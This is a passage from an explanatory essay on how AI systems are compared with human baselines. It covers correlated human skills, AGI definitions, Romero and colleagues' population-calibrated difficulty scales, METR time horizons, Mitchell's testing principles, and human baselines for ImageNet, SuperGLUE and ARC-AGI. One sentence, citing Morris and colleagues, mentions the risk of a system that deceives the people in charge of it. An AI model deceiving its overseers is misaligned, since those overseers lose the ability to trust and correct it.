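However, people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor behind this pattern g, for general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) says that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence mostly without referring to this work. If every pair of skills has a correlation of 0.5 and the scores are jointly normal (they follow the many-dimensional version of the bell curve), the chance rises to 1 in 11.

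The 11 comes from giving each person eleven independent numbers from the same bell curve, one for each skill and one extra. The score in a skill is that skill's number minus the extra one. Any two scores share the extra number, so their correlation is exactly 0.5. The median score is zero, so a person is above the median in a skill when that skill's number is larger than the extra one. A person is above the median in all ten skills when the extra number is the smallest of the eleven, and the chance of that is 1 in 11 because each number is equally likely to be the smallest.

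By the same reasoning, the extra number is equally likely to hold any of the eleven ranks, which gives the chances for looser rules. The last row of the table requires a numerical calculation.

| Requirement | Unrelated skills | Every correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Median or better in at least eight of ten | 1 in 18 | 3 in 11 |
| Median or better in at least nine | 1 in 93 | 2 in 11 |
| Median or better in all ten | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 11 |
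| 99th percentile or better in all ten | 1 in 10²⁰ | About 1 in 100,000 |

Burnell and colleagues count a system as having significant weaknesses if it falls below the human median in even one faculty. If people's scores across faculties correlate at 0.5, ten people out of eleven have significant weaknesses by this rule. A machine that has to be average at everything therefore has to meet a higher standard than the average person does. Morris and colleagues avoid part of the problem by requiring a system to reach a given level on most tasks rather than all. They expect the right share to be very high but below 100 percent, partly because individual people's abilities are uneven too.

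By the same calculation, a machine exactly at the median in all ten faculties would equal or beat only 1 person in 11 in every faculty. Nine in eleven would be better than the machine in some faculties and worse in others. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median in all ten can match at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty taken separately, but not necessarily of all ten together.

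It would be fairer to compare the machine's weakest skill with the typical person's weakest skill. If skills correlate at 0.5, half of all people have at least one skill below about the 14th percentile. If skills are unrelated, the figure is about the 7th. A machine whose weakest skill is at the 20th percentile is then less uneven than most people, while one that is below nearly everyone at learning or memory is more uneven. This supports Chen and colleagues' refusal to require mastery of everything, but it doesn't show that current models pass. That would require measuring how weak their weakest skills are.

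A severe deficit may not rule out general intelligence either. In the discussion at Daily Nous, David Duffy compared a model that can't recall earlier conversations to a patient with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, and argued that such deficits don't make a mind any less generally intelligent. But these patients usually developed their abilities before they fell ill, so they show that someone can keep general intelligence without forming new memories, not that a mind could acquire it that way.

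No one will know how the ten faculties correlate until the same people are tested on all of them. The second stage of Google DeepMind's protocol would provide this data if each participant took tests for every faculty. The testers could then report what share of the sample would pass under the rule they apply to the machine.

### Choosing a standard by its use

For an employer who wants to replace workers, the right comparison is with people who do the job, on all the tasks that make it up. Percentiles of skilled adults suit this purpose better than the typical adult, who can't draft a contract or wire a house. In its charter, OpenAI uses the term AGI for systems that act largely on their own and do better than people at most work that has economic value, and Morris and colleagues match that to their Exceptional level. The machine doesn't need skills unrelated to the job, such as music for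 a bookkeeping system, but it does need to handle the actual workflow, which is why Burnell and colleagues say that cognitive tests can't replace a trial in the setting where the system will work.

A whole economy is harder to replace than a single worker. In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) argue that human intelligence is mainly social and collective, so a comparison with an isolated individual leaves out much of it. An engineer who writes badly, for example, can ask a colleague to check the report. A system meant to replace the whole office would have to match the best-suited person for each task, so requiring it to be strong in every skill is reasonable, even though no individual could meet that standard.

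A machine's risk depends more on its strongest abilities than on its average. A system that knows more about toxic chemicals than nearly all chemists could help a poisoner even if it ranks below most adults in planning and social understanding. Failing the typical-adult standard therefore doesn't show that a system is safe. For this reason, Morris and colleagues warn about the order in which a system acquires skills, since gaining strong chemical engineering skills before strong ethical reasoning may be dangerous. They associate the Expert level with mass job loss, and the Exceptional and Superhuman levels with most worries about catastrophe, such as a system that deceives the people in charge of it because it outperforms them in many fields.

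A researcher who wants to describe what kind of mind a machine has, if it has one, needs a broad sample of people and a separate score for each ability. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) criticises the habit of treating thought as something a system either has at a human level or lacks entirely. Cognitive capacities come in degrees and vary among people too, so a model that is worse than the average person at guessing what others believe may still be better at it than some adults. A comparison with experts would hide this by placing the model and most people together at the bottom of the scale.

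## The view that human level is a range and not a single point

Some researchers want to describe a machine by its position among people, separately for each ability, rather than choose between the average adult, the expert and the best person alive as the standard. People differ widely at almost any task, and one person may be quick at arithmetic but poor at guessing what others think. The percentile profiles in Google DeepMind's framework also place a machine among people this way, but a percentile still depends on which tasks the testers chose and whom they recruited.

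A single baseline combines the choice of test with the choice of people who take it. Suppose a group averages 60 percent. That could be a weak group on an easy test or a strong group on a hard one. A machine that also scores 60 percent has reached "human level" in both cases, though it may have matched schoolchildren at fractions or physicists at physics. The baseline is also useful only for its own test. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that when developers replace a benchmark that has become too easy, the old baseline doesn't help interpret scores on the new questions.

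Romero and colleagues take their remedy from measurement theory, the study of what numbers can mean when people use them to describe things. Scientists built temperature scales by agreeing on familiar reference points, such as freezing and boiling water, and could then compare temperatures far outside that range. Romero and colleagues want to build a scale for mental abilities in the same way, so that it can place a school class, a professor and a machine, and extend past the best human.

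People's scores on a benchmark span a wide range. A machine at the 5th percentile of human scores and one at the 95th are both within it, so "human level" is informative only when the speaker says where in that range the machine falls.

### Turning test questions into a scale

The method starts with five public sources of test questions for which researchers know what share of people answered correctly.

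| Source | People who took the test | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 on mathematics, reading and science |
| TIMSS | Pupils aged about 9–10 and 13–14 in dozens of countries | 300 on mathematics and science |
| ICAR | Mostly students in the main sample, about three-quarters of them in the United States | 25 on verbal reasoning and on series of letters and numbers |
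| UK Biobank | 168,415 adults aged 40 to 69 | 13 reasoning questions in two minutes |
| ReliabilityBench | 189 residents of the United States and the United Kingdom | 401 on subjects from simple sums to science |

A language model then rates what each question demands on 18 scales called ADeLe, which Zhou and others published in 2025. The scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, as well as five fields of knowledge. One scale measures how unusual the task is, and another, called volume, rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs to complete the task. Rubrics describe the levels from 0 to 5. The rating depends only on the question and its scoring rules, not on who answered it correctly.

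The success rates, however, come from particular groups, such as schoolchildren or middle-aged Britons, so a language model also estimates how the whole world would do. One PISA question gives a formula that links a man's step length to his steps per minute and asks how fast he walks. In the PISA sample, 19 percent answered correctly. The model receives the question, this figure and a description of the pupils, and has to estimate the chance that a randomly chosen person in the world would answer correctly, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting and health.

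A formula turns this estimated share, p, into a level of difficulty:

L = −log_B(p)

B is the base of the scale, and each level up divides the share of people who would succeed by B. If B is 10, a question that 10 percent of the world's people would solve is at level 1, one that 1 percent would solve is at level 2 (−log₁₀(0.01) = 2), and one that 0.1 percent would solve is at level 3.

ADeLe's makers had assumed a base of about 10 for every ability. To check this, Romero and colleagues took the questions whose highest demand was on a given ability, averaged their estimated difficulty at each rated level and fitted a straight line to the averages. The slope of the line gives the base. The last column of the table below is calculated from the base and covers the four steps from level 1 to level 5.

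| Scale | Base | The share who succeed falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumption | 10 | 10,000 |
| Volume | 32 | about 1,000,000 |
| Attention | 17.2 | about 87,000 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | about 670 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | about 7 |

Level 5 in attention is therefore far rarer among people than level 5 in comprehension, so comparing a machine's levels across abilities on the original scales would have been misleading. Romero and colleagues report that, on the adjusted scales, current AI ranks higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities.

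The bases are rough estimates. Each line is fitted to at most five averages, and for comprehension it explains only 43 percent of the variation among them. For social understanding, the line slopes the wrong way, so questions rated harder came out as easier. Romero and colleagues attribute this to having too few questions at the higher levels.

### How well a language model can estimate a population

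Nobody has given these tests to a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues checked the method on cases where they knew the answer. They told five language models how one subgroup, such as women or the pupils of one country, had done on a question, and asked them to estimate the success rate of everyone who took the test. For comparison, they also report how close the subgroup's own rate was to the overall rate.

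| Test | Average error, models | Average error, no model | Correlation, models | Correlation, no model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 0.03–0.04 | 0.07 | 0.92–0.98 | 0.95 |
| TIMSS | 0.12–0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53–0.71 | 0.83 |

An error of 0.03 means that the estimate was off by 3 percentage points on average. On ICAR, the models' correlations are high, but the subgroup's unadjusted rate already correlates at 0.95 with the overall rate, and two of the five models did worse than that. (Members of the subgroup also count towards the whole, which helps both methods.) The models still roughly halved the average error. On TIMSS, they mostly made the estimates worse. All five had lower correlations than the unadjusted rates, and only two had a slightly smaller error. This comparison is approximate, since the figures without a model are averages over groups and may cover somewhat different questions.

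On TIMSS, the correlation was about 0.59 in a cluster of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, but about 0.02 in a cluster that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues argue that the method gets less reliable with cultural distance from the models' training data, rather than failing at random. Even if they are right, the scale is also supposed to represent people outside the English-speaking countries, who make up most of the world's population.

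Success rates for the whole world's population are even harder to estimate, and the models' estimates differed. On ICAR, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates for the world differed from the observed success rates by 17 percentage points on average, and Grok 3's by 34. On TIMSS, the difference was 9 points for DeepSeek and 43 to 45 for the other four models. Without test results from a representative sample of the world's population, no one can tell which model's estimates are closer to the true rates.

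Errors in estimating how many people can solve a question matter most for hard questions, because a level depends on ratios. If half the world can solve a question and the estimate is 3 percentage points too high, the level falls only from 0.30 to 0.28. If 1 percent can solve it, the same error raises the estimate to 4 percent and lowers the level from 2 to 1.4. There are also fewer data on hard questions. Most of the questions come from school tests or short reasoning tests, and easy ones greatly outnumber hard ones. If 1 person in 1,000 could solve a question, there would be an 83 percent chance that none of ReliabilityBench's 189 participants could. Guessing also makes hard questions look easier. About 25 percent of people answer a four-option question correctly by luck, so its level will rarely exceed 0.6 without a correction for guessing. The upper part of the scale, where experts and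 the strongest models would be expected to fall, is therefore mostly extrapolation.

The method also leaves out every question that needs a picture. Its scale for spatial reasoning comes from verbal descriptions of space, so the method can't measure whether a model's visual ability matches people's.

Romero and colleagues reply to worries about the reference population by comparing it to the choice of the metre, but the comparison is only partly right because changing the population can reverse which of two questions is easier. They argue that one could define a unit of length from the average human foot and measure anything with it, and that the choice of unit wouldn't matter much. Changing from metres to feet multiplies every length by the same number, so the order of lengths stays the same. But suppose 60 percent of adults and 10 percent of children can solve a fractions problem, while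 50 percent of adults and 45 percent of children can solve a riddle. Among adults, the fractions problem is easier. If a third of the population are children, about 43 percent solve the fractions problem and 48 percent solve the riddle, so the riddle is easier. The ADeLe rubrics limit this problem because they set the order of the levels without reference to any population, but the spacing between levels still depends on the population chosen.

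### Working time as a scale

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, uses a simpler human scale. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a person needs to complete it, much like ADeLe's volume scale. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model is expected to complete half the time. The model itself usually works several times faster than a person.

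METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures tasks by how long they take professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the model and work as fast as they can. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. Where it has no reliable times from such attempts, it uses experts' estimates or times from its quality checks of the task. Leaving out failed attempts may make hard tasks look shorter than they are. But METR thinks its times are probably too long overall, because the contractors lack the background of someone who does the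 job every day.

The model attempts each task several times, and METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write such a curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the task's human time, h is the 50 percent horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half whatever the value of b. For a hypothetical model with h at two hours and b at 1, the chance is 80 percent on half-hour tasks and 20 percent on eight-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon is therefore only half an hour. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that success half the time is a low bar when the main weakness of these systems is reliability. METR also publishes 80 percent horizons, but it has none at 99 percent, since that would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

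METR can use only tasks that a newcomer can start without knowing the project, that have a clear end, and that a program can score. Software offers many such tasks, but most jobs involve other people and results that someone has to judge. Lee (2026) observes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that in offices, goals may change during a project and colleagues may disagree about whether the work was done well. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. Witkin concludes in *Against the METR graph* that we can learn almost nothing from the measure about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of office workers. That is a fair warning against reading a horizon as a forecast for every job, but the measure is more useful than Witkin allows as a record of progress on self-contained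 programming tasks.

#### The latest horizons

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The problem began with earlier models. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the task set has few very long tasks and that estimates of how long they take humans are more often guesses. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that interval covers about 15 months of progress. Changing the tasks can also change the estimate for the same model. When METR (2026) changed its task set in January, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, and GPT-5's rose by 55 percent.

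METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. It found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. Models designed new AI tests for METR, but its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model can therefore have a long time horizon for coding and a much shorter one for work that depends on judgement.

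Figures from inside companies vary just as much. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their success rate was 79 percent at monitoring training runs but 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Differences in task length may explain some of this spread.

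In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from company data that models succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark are about 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap may come from whose time is measured. An expert in a particular field may be up to ten times as fast as METR's generally skilled contractors, so the same work counts as a much shorter task when timed by the expert. Even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of three to four times, which messier tasks could help explain. Naam's comparison is therefore good evidence against treating METR's hours as ordinary office hours, but weaker evidence that METR measured its own tasks badly.

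### Whether a human scale means the same for a machine

Even a perfectly calibrated scale might measure different things in people and machines. Mitchell argues in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that tests made for people depend on assumptions about how people answer. On a medical licensing exam, for example, a model may have seen the question in training, worked from close variants of it, or picked up a pattern in the answers unrelated to medicine.

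Mitchell, an AI researcher who presented this argument as a keynote at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, recommends methods that psychologists use with babies and animals. She gives six principles:

- watch for one's own tendency to see human traits in other beings
- run control experiments that could show another explanation to be right
- vary the questions to see whether the ability holds up
- find out how the subject reaches its answers
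- separate what it knows from what it can show
- study its errors and publish negative results

Her example of a control experiment is Clever Hans, a German horse that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. A board of experts declared the ability genuine in 1904. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then showed that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans had been stopping when he saw small changes in the questioner's expression. He could have reached a respectable level on a human arithmetic scale, but the result would have reflected his skill at reading faces.

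Mitchell and Martha Lewis found a comparable problem in language models. Their puzzles asked, for instance, how to change the string pqrs in the way that abc changes to abd. In some versions they shuffled the alphabet or replaced its letters with symbols. People did about as well on these as on the originals, but the GPT models did substantially worse. On a scale calibrated with people, both versions would therefore be equally hard, even though the altered ones were harder for those models. In another experiment, when o3 and two other models solved simple ARC-style puzzles correctly, they stated the intended rule about 70 percent of the time, compared with about 90 percent for people. Some of the models' rules used the numbers that stood for colours, which people looking at the coloured grids never see. Newer models may do better, but this can't be determined from a score alone.

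Romero and colleagues reply that people and machines tend to fail on the same questions, provided researchers measure difficulty well. They cite a 2024 study by Zhou and others in which models' success on tasks such as addition and anagrams fell along a logistic curve as difficulty rose. METR's data show the same relation between models' success and the time humans take to complete a task. Neither curve would fit if entirely different things were hard for machines.

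Human difficulty predicts machine difficulty on average, but only loosely for individual tasks. METR reports that a GPT-5 agent with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If human time captured everything that made a task hard for the agent, the agent should have succeeded about half the time on nearly all of these tasks.

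The relation between human time and difficulty for AI is also uneven across the scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and elsewhere the relation was close to linear. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

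ADeLe can account for some of Mitchell's examples because it rates several demands at once. A puzzle with a shuffled alphabet should rate higher for being unusual, so a drop in a model's score would be expected. But the people who write the rubrics have to know beforehand what might affect a machine's performance, and the experts who examined Clever Hans did not think to rate questions by whether he could see a face. Researchers could look for such omissions by writing new pairs of questions with identical ratings on all 18 scales. If a model reliably solves one question in a pair and fails the other, while people do equally well on both, the scales are missing something that affects the model's performance.

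## How human baselines are collected and how they move the score

To compare a machine with people, researchers have to recruit, pay and test participants, set a time limit, decide which attempts count and combine many answers into one number. In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) drew on earlier writing about measurement theory and AI evaluation to recommend how to design, carry out and report human baselines. They condensed their framework into a checklist, used it to review 115 baselines, and found fault with both the rigour and the documentation of existing methods.

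Even a rigorous human baseline is of little use to a reader who can't find out how many people took the test. Under the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a developer who reports, say, the best person's score next to the machine's average should justify that choice. A well-known case from computer vision shows how much the comparison can change with whose score is reported.

### The annotator behind 5.1 percent

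In ImageNet's main competition, a program had five guesses at which of 1,000 labels belonged to a photograph, and failed if no guess matched the answer key. Russakovsky and colleagues tested people on the same task for *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). They built a web page that showed a photograph beside the list of labels, with 13 example pictures for each label. Untrained people found the task extremely hard, mainly because they didn't know which labels existed. The researchers therefore relied on two annotators who practised first, and compared them with GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner.

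| Annotator | Practice images | Test images | Annotator's error | GoogLeNet's error on the same images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 500 | 1,500 | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Second | 100 | 258 | 12.0% | 5.8% |

GoogLeNet made more errors than the first annotator and half as many as the second. Only the first annotator's figure became famous as "human error". Karpathy, who wrote the labelling program, listed that figure on the program's web page as the error rate of "our best annotators" after a lot of training, although it came from one person.

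In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported an error of 4.94 percent and claimed the first published result to surpass human performance on the task. Its error was 0.16 percentage points lower than the annotator's. With 1,500 images, sampling error alone gives the annotator's figure a range of roughly 4.1 to 6.3 percent, so the result didn't establish that the program was better than even this one person. The paper also cautioned that its result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising objects in general.

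The annotator's mistakes also came mostly from a lack of expertise and practice rather than poor eyesight. Of 76 errors, Russakovsky and colleagues attributed 28 to fine distinctions, such as those among the more than 120 dog breeds on the list, and 18 to not knowing that the right label was available. They expected specialists to make fewer errors on fine distinctions, and practice to reduce the errors from overlooked labels. Without those 46 errors, the error rate would have been 2 percent. The test already took some 25 hours, at about a minute per image, which helps explain why so few people did it.

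Combining the two annotators' answers changes the result again. Of the 204 images they both labelled, the first annotator got 11 wrong and GoogLeNet got 10 wrong, but there were only 5 that both people got wrong. Counting an image as correct when either person was right gives an error of 2.4 percent, half of GoogLeNet's. This figure is optimistic, because two people who disagree don't know which of them is right.

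Errors in the answer key affect all of these numbers. Russakovsky and colleagues judged 5 of the 1,500 labels (0.3 percent) to be wrong. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) put the share at about 12 percent for the validation images, a separate set. That is close to the lower of the two figures Guo reports. A third of the validation images showed objects from more than one class. With corrected labels, accuracy rose by at most 1.2 points for classifiers trained in the usual way, but by 5 to 6 points for language models that accept images. A likely reason is that the classifiers had learned the habits of ImageNet's labellers, including their mistakes. People who practise on a few hundred images have less chance to learn those habits, so a faulty key probably lowers their scores more than a classifier's.

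### Small samples and majority votes

Tests of language understanding produced similar claims a few years later. SuperGLUE combines ten tasks, such as answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. By 2023, the human baseline had fallen to eighth place in the benchmark's public ranking. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined how the benchmark's makers had obtained that baseline.

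On seven of the ten tasks, people answered only part of the test set, while the machines answered all of it. People answered 100 of the 3,245 yes-or-no questions and scored 89 percent, while the best of the five leading systems scored 92.4 percent. With 100 questions, the human score could be anywhere from about 81 to 94 percent, a range that includes the machine's score.

The tasks also combine people's answers in different ways. On most of them, several workers answer each question and the majority's answer counts. On a task called Word in Context, where the solver decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the baseline of 80 percent is an average of individual scores. Majority voting can raise the score considerably. If five workers are each right 80 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 94 percent of the time. The "human"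 label in the ranking therefore covers both the score of a typical worker and the score of a small group.

Word in Context also has a questionable answer key. At a conference in Copenhagen in 2022, 25 people who work on language technology judged six of its examples, and the majority contradicted the key on three of them. According to the key, "fall" means the same in "fall asleep" and in "she fell to pieces after she lost her work", but 17 of the 25 disagreed. The six examples look deliberately difficult, so this doesn't show that half the key is wrong. But on such items, a low human score shows only that people disagree with a dictionary.

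Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay lowered the baselines too. Hourly rates ranged from $3.60 to $23.75, and machines clearly lead on the task with the lowest known rate. But the workers on the yes-or-no questions earned the highest rate and still scored below the machines, so pay can't be the whole explanation. Nobody tested the effect of pay directly by giving the same questions to well-paid and badly paid workers.

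Declerck and colleagues describe better evidence from an earlier study by Nangia and Bowman. It used GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, and kept only the questions on which all five annotators agreed. People's lead over the machines grew by more than 3 points on average. Part of that is automatic, since dropping the questions people disagree about raises the human score. More tellingly, on some tasks the machines did worse on the agreed questions than on the full set, even though the agreed questions should have been the clearest. The machines had apparently learned quirks of the data that helped them on unclear or mislabelled items.

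Declerck and colleagues conclude that no real evidence supports the claims of superhuman performance, and that the same flaws prevent anyone from claiming the opposite. They recommend training and motivating the people tested, describing who they were and what they earned, and publishing each person's answers. Readers could then calculate the average, the majority vote and the best person's score themselves instead of relying on the benchmark maker's choice.

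Some baselines come from people who didn't know they were taking a test. In *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, Collins (2024) re-examined data from a 2023 study that compared ChatGPT with doctors. The researchers had taken 195 questions and doctors' replies to them from a Reddit forum, then had ChatGPT answer the same questions. Raters judged 78 percent of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, compared with 22 percent of the doctors'. Collins found that the doctors' replies averaged 52 words and ChatGPT's 211, and that one doctor had answered a question about arm pain in five words. The doctors' replies are a fair baseline for free advice on Reddit but a poor one for what a doctor can tell a patient in a consultation. Collins also points out that people tend to compare AI with an ideal doctor when they discuss replacing doctors, although patients meet doctors of varying skill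 and patience.

### An individual, an average and a panel

The first two versions of ARC-AGI each have several human baselines, which differ widely. Chollet and colleagues report that two individuals scored 97 and 98 percent on the private puzzles of version 1. They acknowledge that ARC Prize had no official baseline collected under consistent conditions. *H-ARC* (2024) tested a much larger group of online workers on the public puzzles. The average worker solved about 64 percent of the harder public set. For 98.8 percent of the public puzzles, at least one of the roughly ten people who tried the puzzle solved it.

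In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76 percent on version 1 with moderate computing costs and 88 percent at an estimated $20,000 per puzzle. That put it above the average online worker and below both individuals, though each comparison used somewhat different puzzles. Chollet and colleagues write that o3 had passed the "nominal human baseline".

For version 2, ARC Prize ran its own sessions with 407 people. They worked alone at computers in a conference room for 90 minutes and earned $115 to $150, plus $5 for each puzzle solved. Several averages are in circulation:

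| What the figure covers | Share solved |
|---|---|
| All attempts at test grids in the sessions, including puzzles ARC Prize later dropped | 62% |
| Attempted test grids, counting all human evaluations | 66% |
| Attempts at the selected puzzles, averaged by puzzle | 75% |
| Selected puzzles that at least two people solved | 100% |

ARC Prize has also given a round figure of 60 percent for the average test-taker. The 75 percent figure may be too high a baseline for machines, because ARC Prize put the puzzles that most people solved easily into a public training set, and machines' official scores come from the harder sets.

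The 100 percent human score is a panel's combined result. ARC Prize admitted a puzzle only if at least two people had solved it, so the score would have been 100 percent whatever the average participant could do. The rule was also slightly more lenient than it sounds, because about a third of the candidate puzzles had more than one test grid, and solving one of the grids within two attempts was enough to count towards admission.

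Pooling raises any group's score, including a group of machines. In the first ARC competition in 2020, the best entry solved about 20 percent of the private puzzles, but 49 percent were solved by at least one entry. Comparing a single model with a panel of people gives only the people this advantage. Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 85 percent on ARC-AGI-2, which is above all the human averages but below the panel's score. Journalists could therefore report that AI had overtaken people on the benchmark while ARC Prize reported that it had not.

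Nothing the participants reported about themselves, including their occupation and their experience with programming, mathematics and puzzles, clearly predicted how well they did. This is some evidence that the puzzles don't favour specialists, but it can't show whether people who sign up for a paid session resemble people who don't.

### Ninety minutes in San Francisco

ARC Prize tested people for ARC-AGI-3 at a centre in San Francisco, usually three days a week. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* counts 458 participants, while *ARC-AGI-3*, the technical paper, counts 486. They played for 90 minutes and received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they finished. Nobody mentioned AI or ARC Prize to them. Each person had one attempt at each game and had never seen it before, since a second attempt would partly have tested memory. They could restart the level they were on,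 with a prompt to stop the game after 20 minutes and a hard limit of 30.

The payment scheme may have discouraged persistence. A few participants skipped quickly from game to game and gave up on the harder ones. ARC Prize excluded their sessions, assuming that they had misunderstood the incentives. But skipping hard games is a sensible way to earn as many $5 bonuses as possible in 90 minutes, so they may have understood the incentives. Other participants may have done the same less obviously. Half of all failed attempts lasted less than 5.9 of the 20 minutes allowed, and some of those people might have finished with more patience or a larger reward. However, ARC Prize didn't count sessions of 30 moves or fewer as attempts, which removes some early failures from the record.

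ARC Prize says that people can solve 100 percent of the games, by which it means that at least two people finished each one. About ten people tried each game, and any game that fewer than two finished went back to its developer or was dropped. Participants tried 414 candidate games, and 135 made it into the benchmark.

Requiring at least two of ten players to finish a game is a lenient rule. If only one person in ten could finish a certain game, the chance that at least two of ten random players would finish it is still 26 percent, so some games that hard could be included. For a game that half of all people can finish, the chance is about 99 percent. The rule proves that somebody can finish each game without training, but not that a typical person can. ARC Prize needs proof that each game is possible in order to argue that a machine's failure isn't due to the game itself.

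### What 42 percent measures

In the human results that ARC Prize published for the 25 public games, players finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. All 10 people who tried the easiest game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished the hardest. One game with a low success rate had 54 attempts, far more than any other. Counting every game equally removes that extra weight and raises the average to 45 percent. The remaining 110 games are private and, according to ARC Prize, significantly harder for both people and machines, so the human completion rate there is probably lower.

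This 42 percent isn't comparable to a machine's score, because the human figure gives no credit for an unfinished game, while the benchmark gives credit for each level completed, with later levels counting more. In a game called ar25, five of ten players finished all eight levels, and the others completed seven, six, six, five and none. Their success rate was 50 percent, but with the benchmark's weights they would average up to 74 percent.

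The benchmark also deducts for extra moves, which the success rate ignores. A player who finishes a game but takes twice the baseline's moves on every level counts as a full success in the 42 percent but would score 25 percent on the benchmark. These two differences have opposite effects on the comparison, so converting one number into the other requires data from the individual games. OpenAI tried to score people on the same scale as the machine and estimated 48 percent for the average tester.

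### Sixteen moves, five scores

The human move count in ARC-AGI-3's squared ratio comes from one chosen player, and the choice greatly affects the score. Suppose ten people try a level and five complete it, in 8, 10, 12, 18 and 24 moves, while a machine completes it in 16.

| Human number of moves | Calculation | Machine's score |
|---|---|---|
| Best player, 8 | (8/16)² | 25% |
| Second-best player, 10 | (10/16)² | 39% |
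| Median of those who completed it, 12 | (12/16)² | 56% |
| Average of those who completed it, 14.4 | (14.4/16)² | 81% |
| Slowest player, 24 | (24/16)² | 225%, cut to 115% by a cap |

ARC Prize squares the ratio of human moves to machine moves to separate systems that are close to human efficiency from inefficient ones. Without the square, a machine that needs twice as many moves as a person would still score 50%. Squaring also increases the effect of the baseline. Using the median player instead of the best player raises the human move count by half but more than doubles the machine's score.

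People would not average 100 percent on this scale either. Measured against the median of 12 moves, the five people who completed the level score 115, 115, 100, 44 and 25 percent, and the five who did not complete it score 0. All ten together average 40 percent.

The median covers only people who completed the level, so the reference player here is the third best of the ten who tried. On an easy level that all ten complete, the reference player is the sixth best, because ARC Prize takes the slower of the middle two when the number of finishers is even. Harder levels therefore set a tougher standard relative to everyone who tried.

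### The change of April 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, its human baseline was the second-best player on each level. ARC Prize replaced this with the median player in April. It explained that on at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could rule out the shortest solution, so the baseline partly rewarded luck. At the same time, it raised a machine's maximum score on a level from 100 to 115 percent. Under the old limit, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100 percent overall.

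According to ARC Prize, the two changes together raised scores by half a percentage point for both people and machines. Such a small gain isn't surprising for machines, since the leading models scored 0.5 percent or less at the time. In the example above, going from the second-best player to the median multiplies a score by 1.44, which takes a machine from 0.4 to about 0.6 percent but a better one from 40 to about 58 percent. The figure is harder to understand for people, who score far higher than those models did. A gain of half a point would mean that the second-best and the median player usually needed almost the same number of moves.

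The new rule changes nothing on the hardest levels, which only two or three people complete, because the median as ARC Prize defines it is still the second-best player. This applies to the final level in 5 of the 25 public games. The final level also counts most, for 29 percent of the total in a game with six levels.

The rule was still in force in November 2026. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* states it in the same terms, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), a paper from that month on a system for playing the games, also uses it. However, the methodology page limits a level's score to 115 percent, while the technical paper's equation applies the limit before squaring, which allows scores up to 132 percent.

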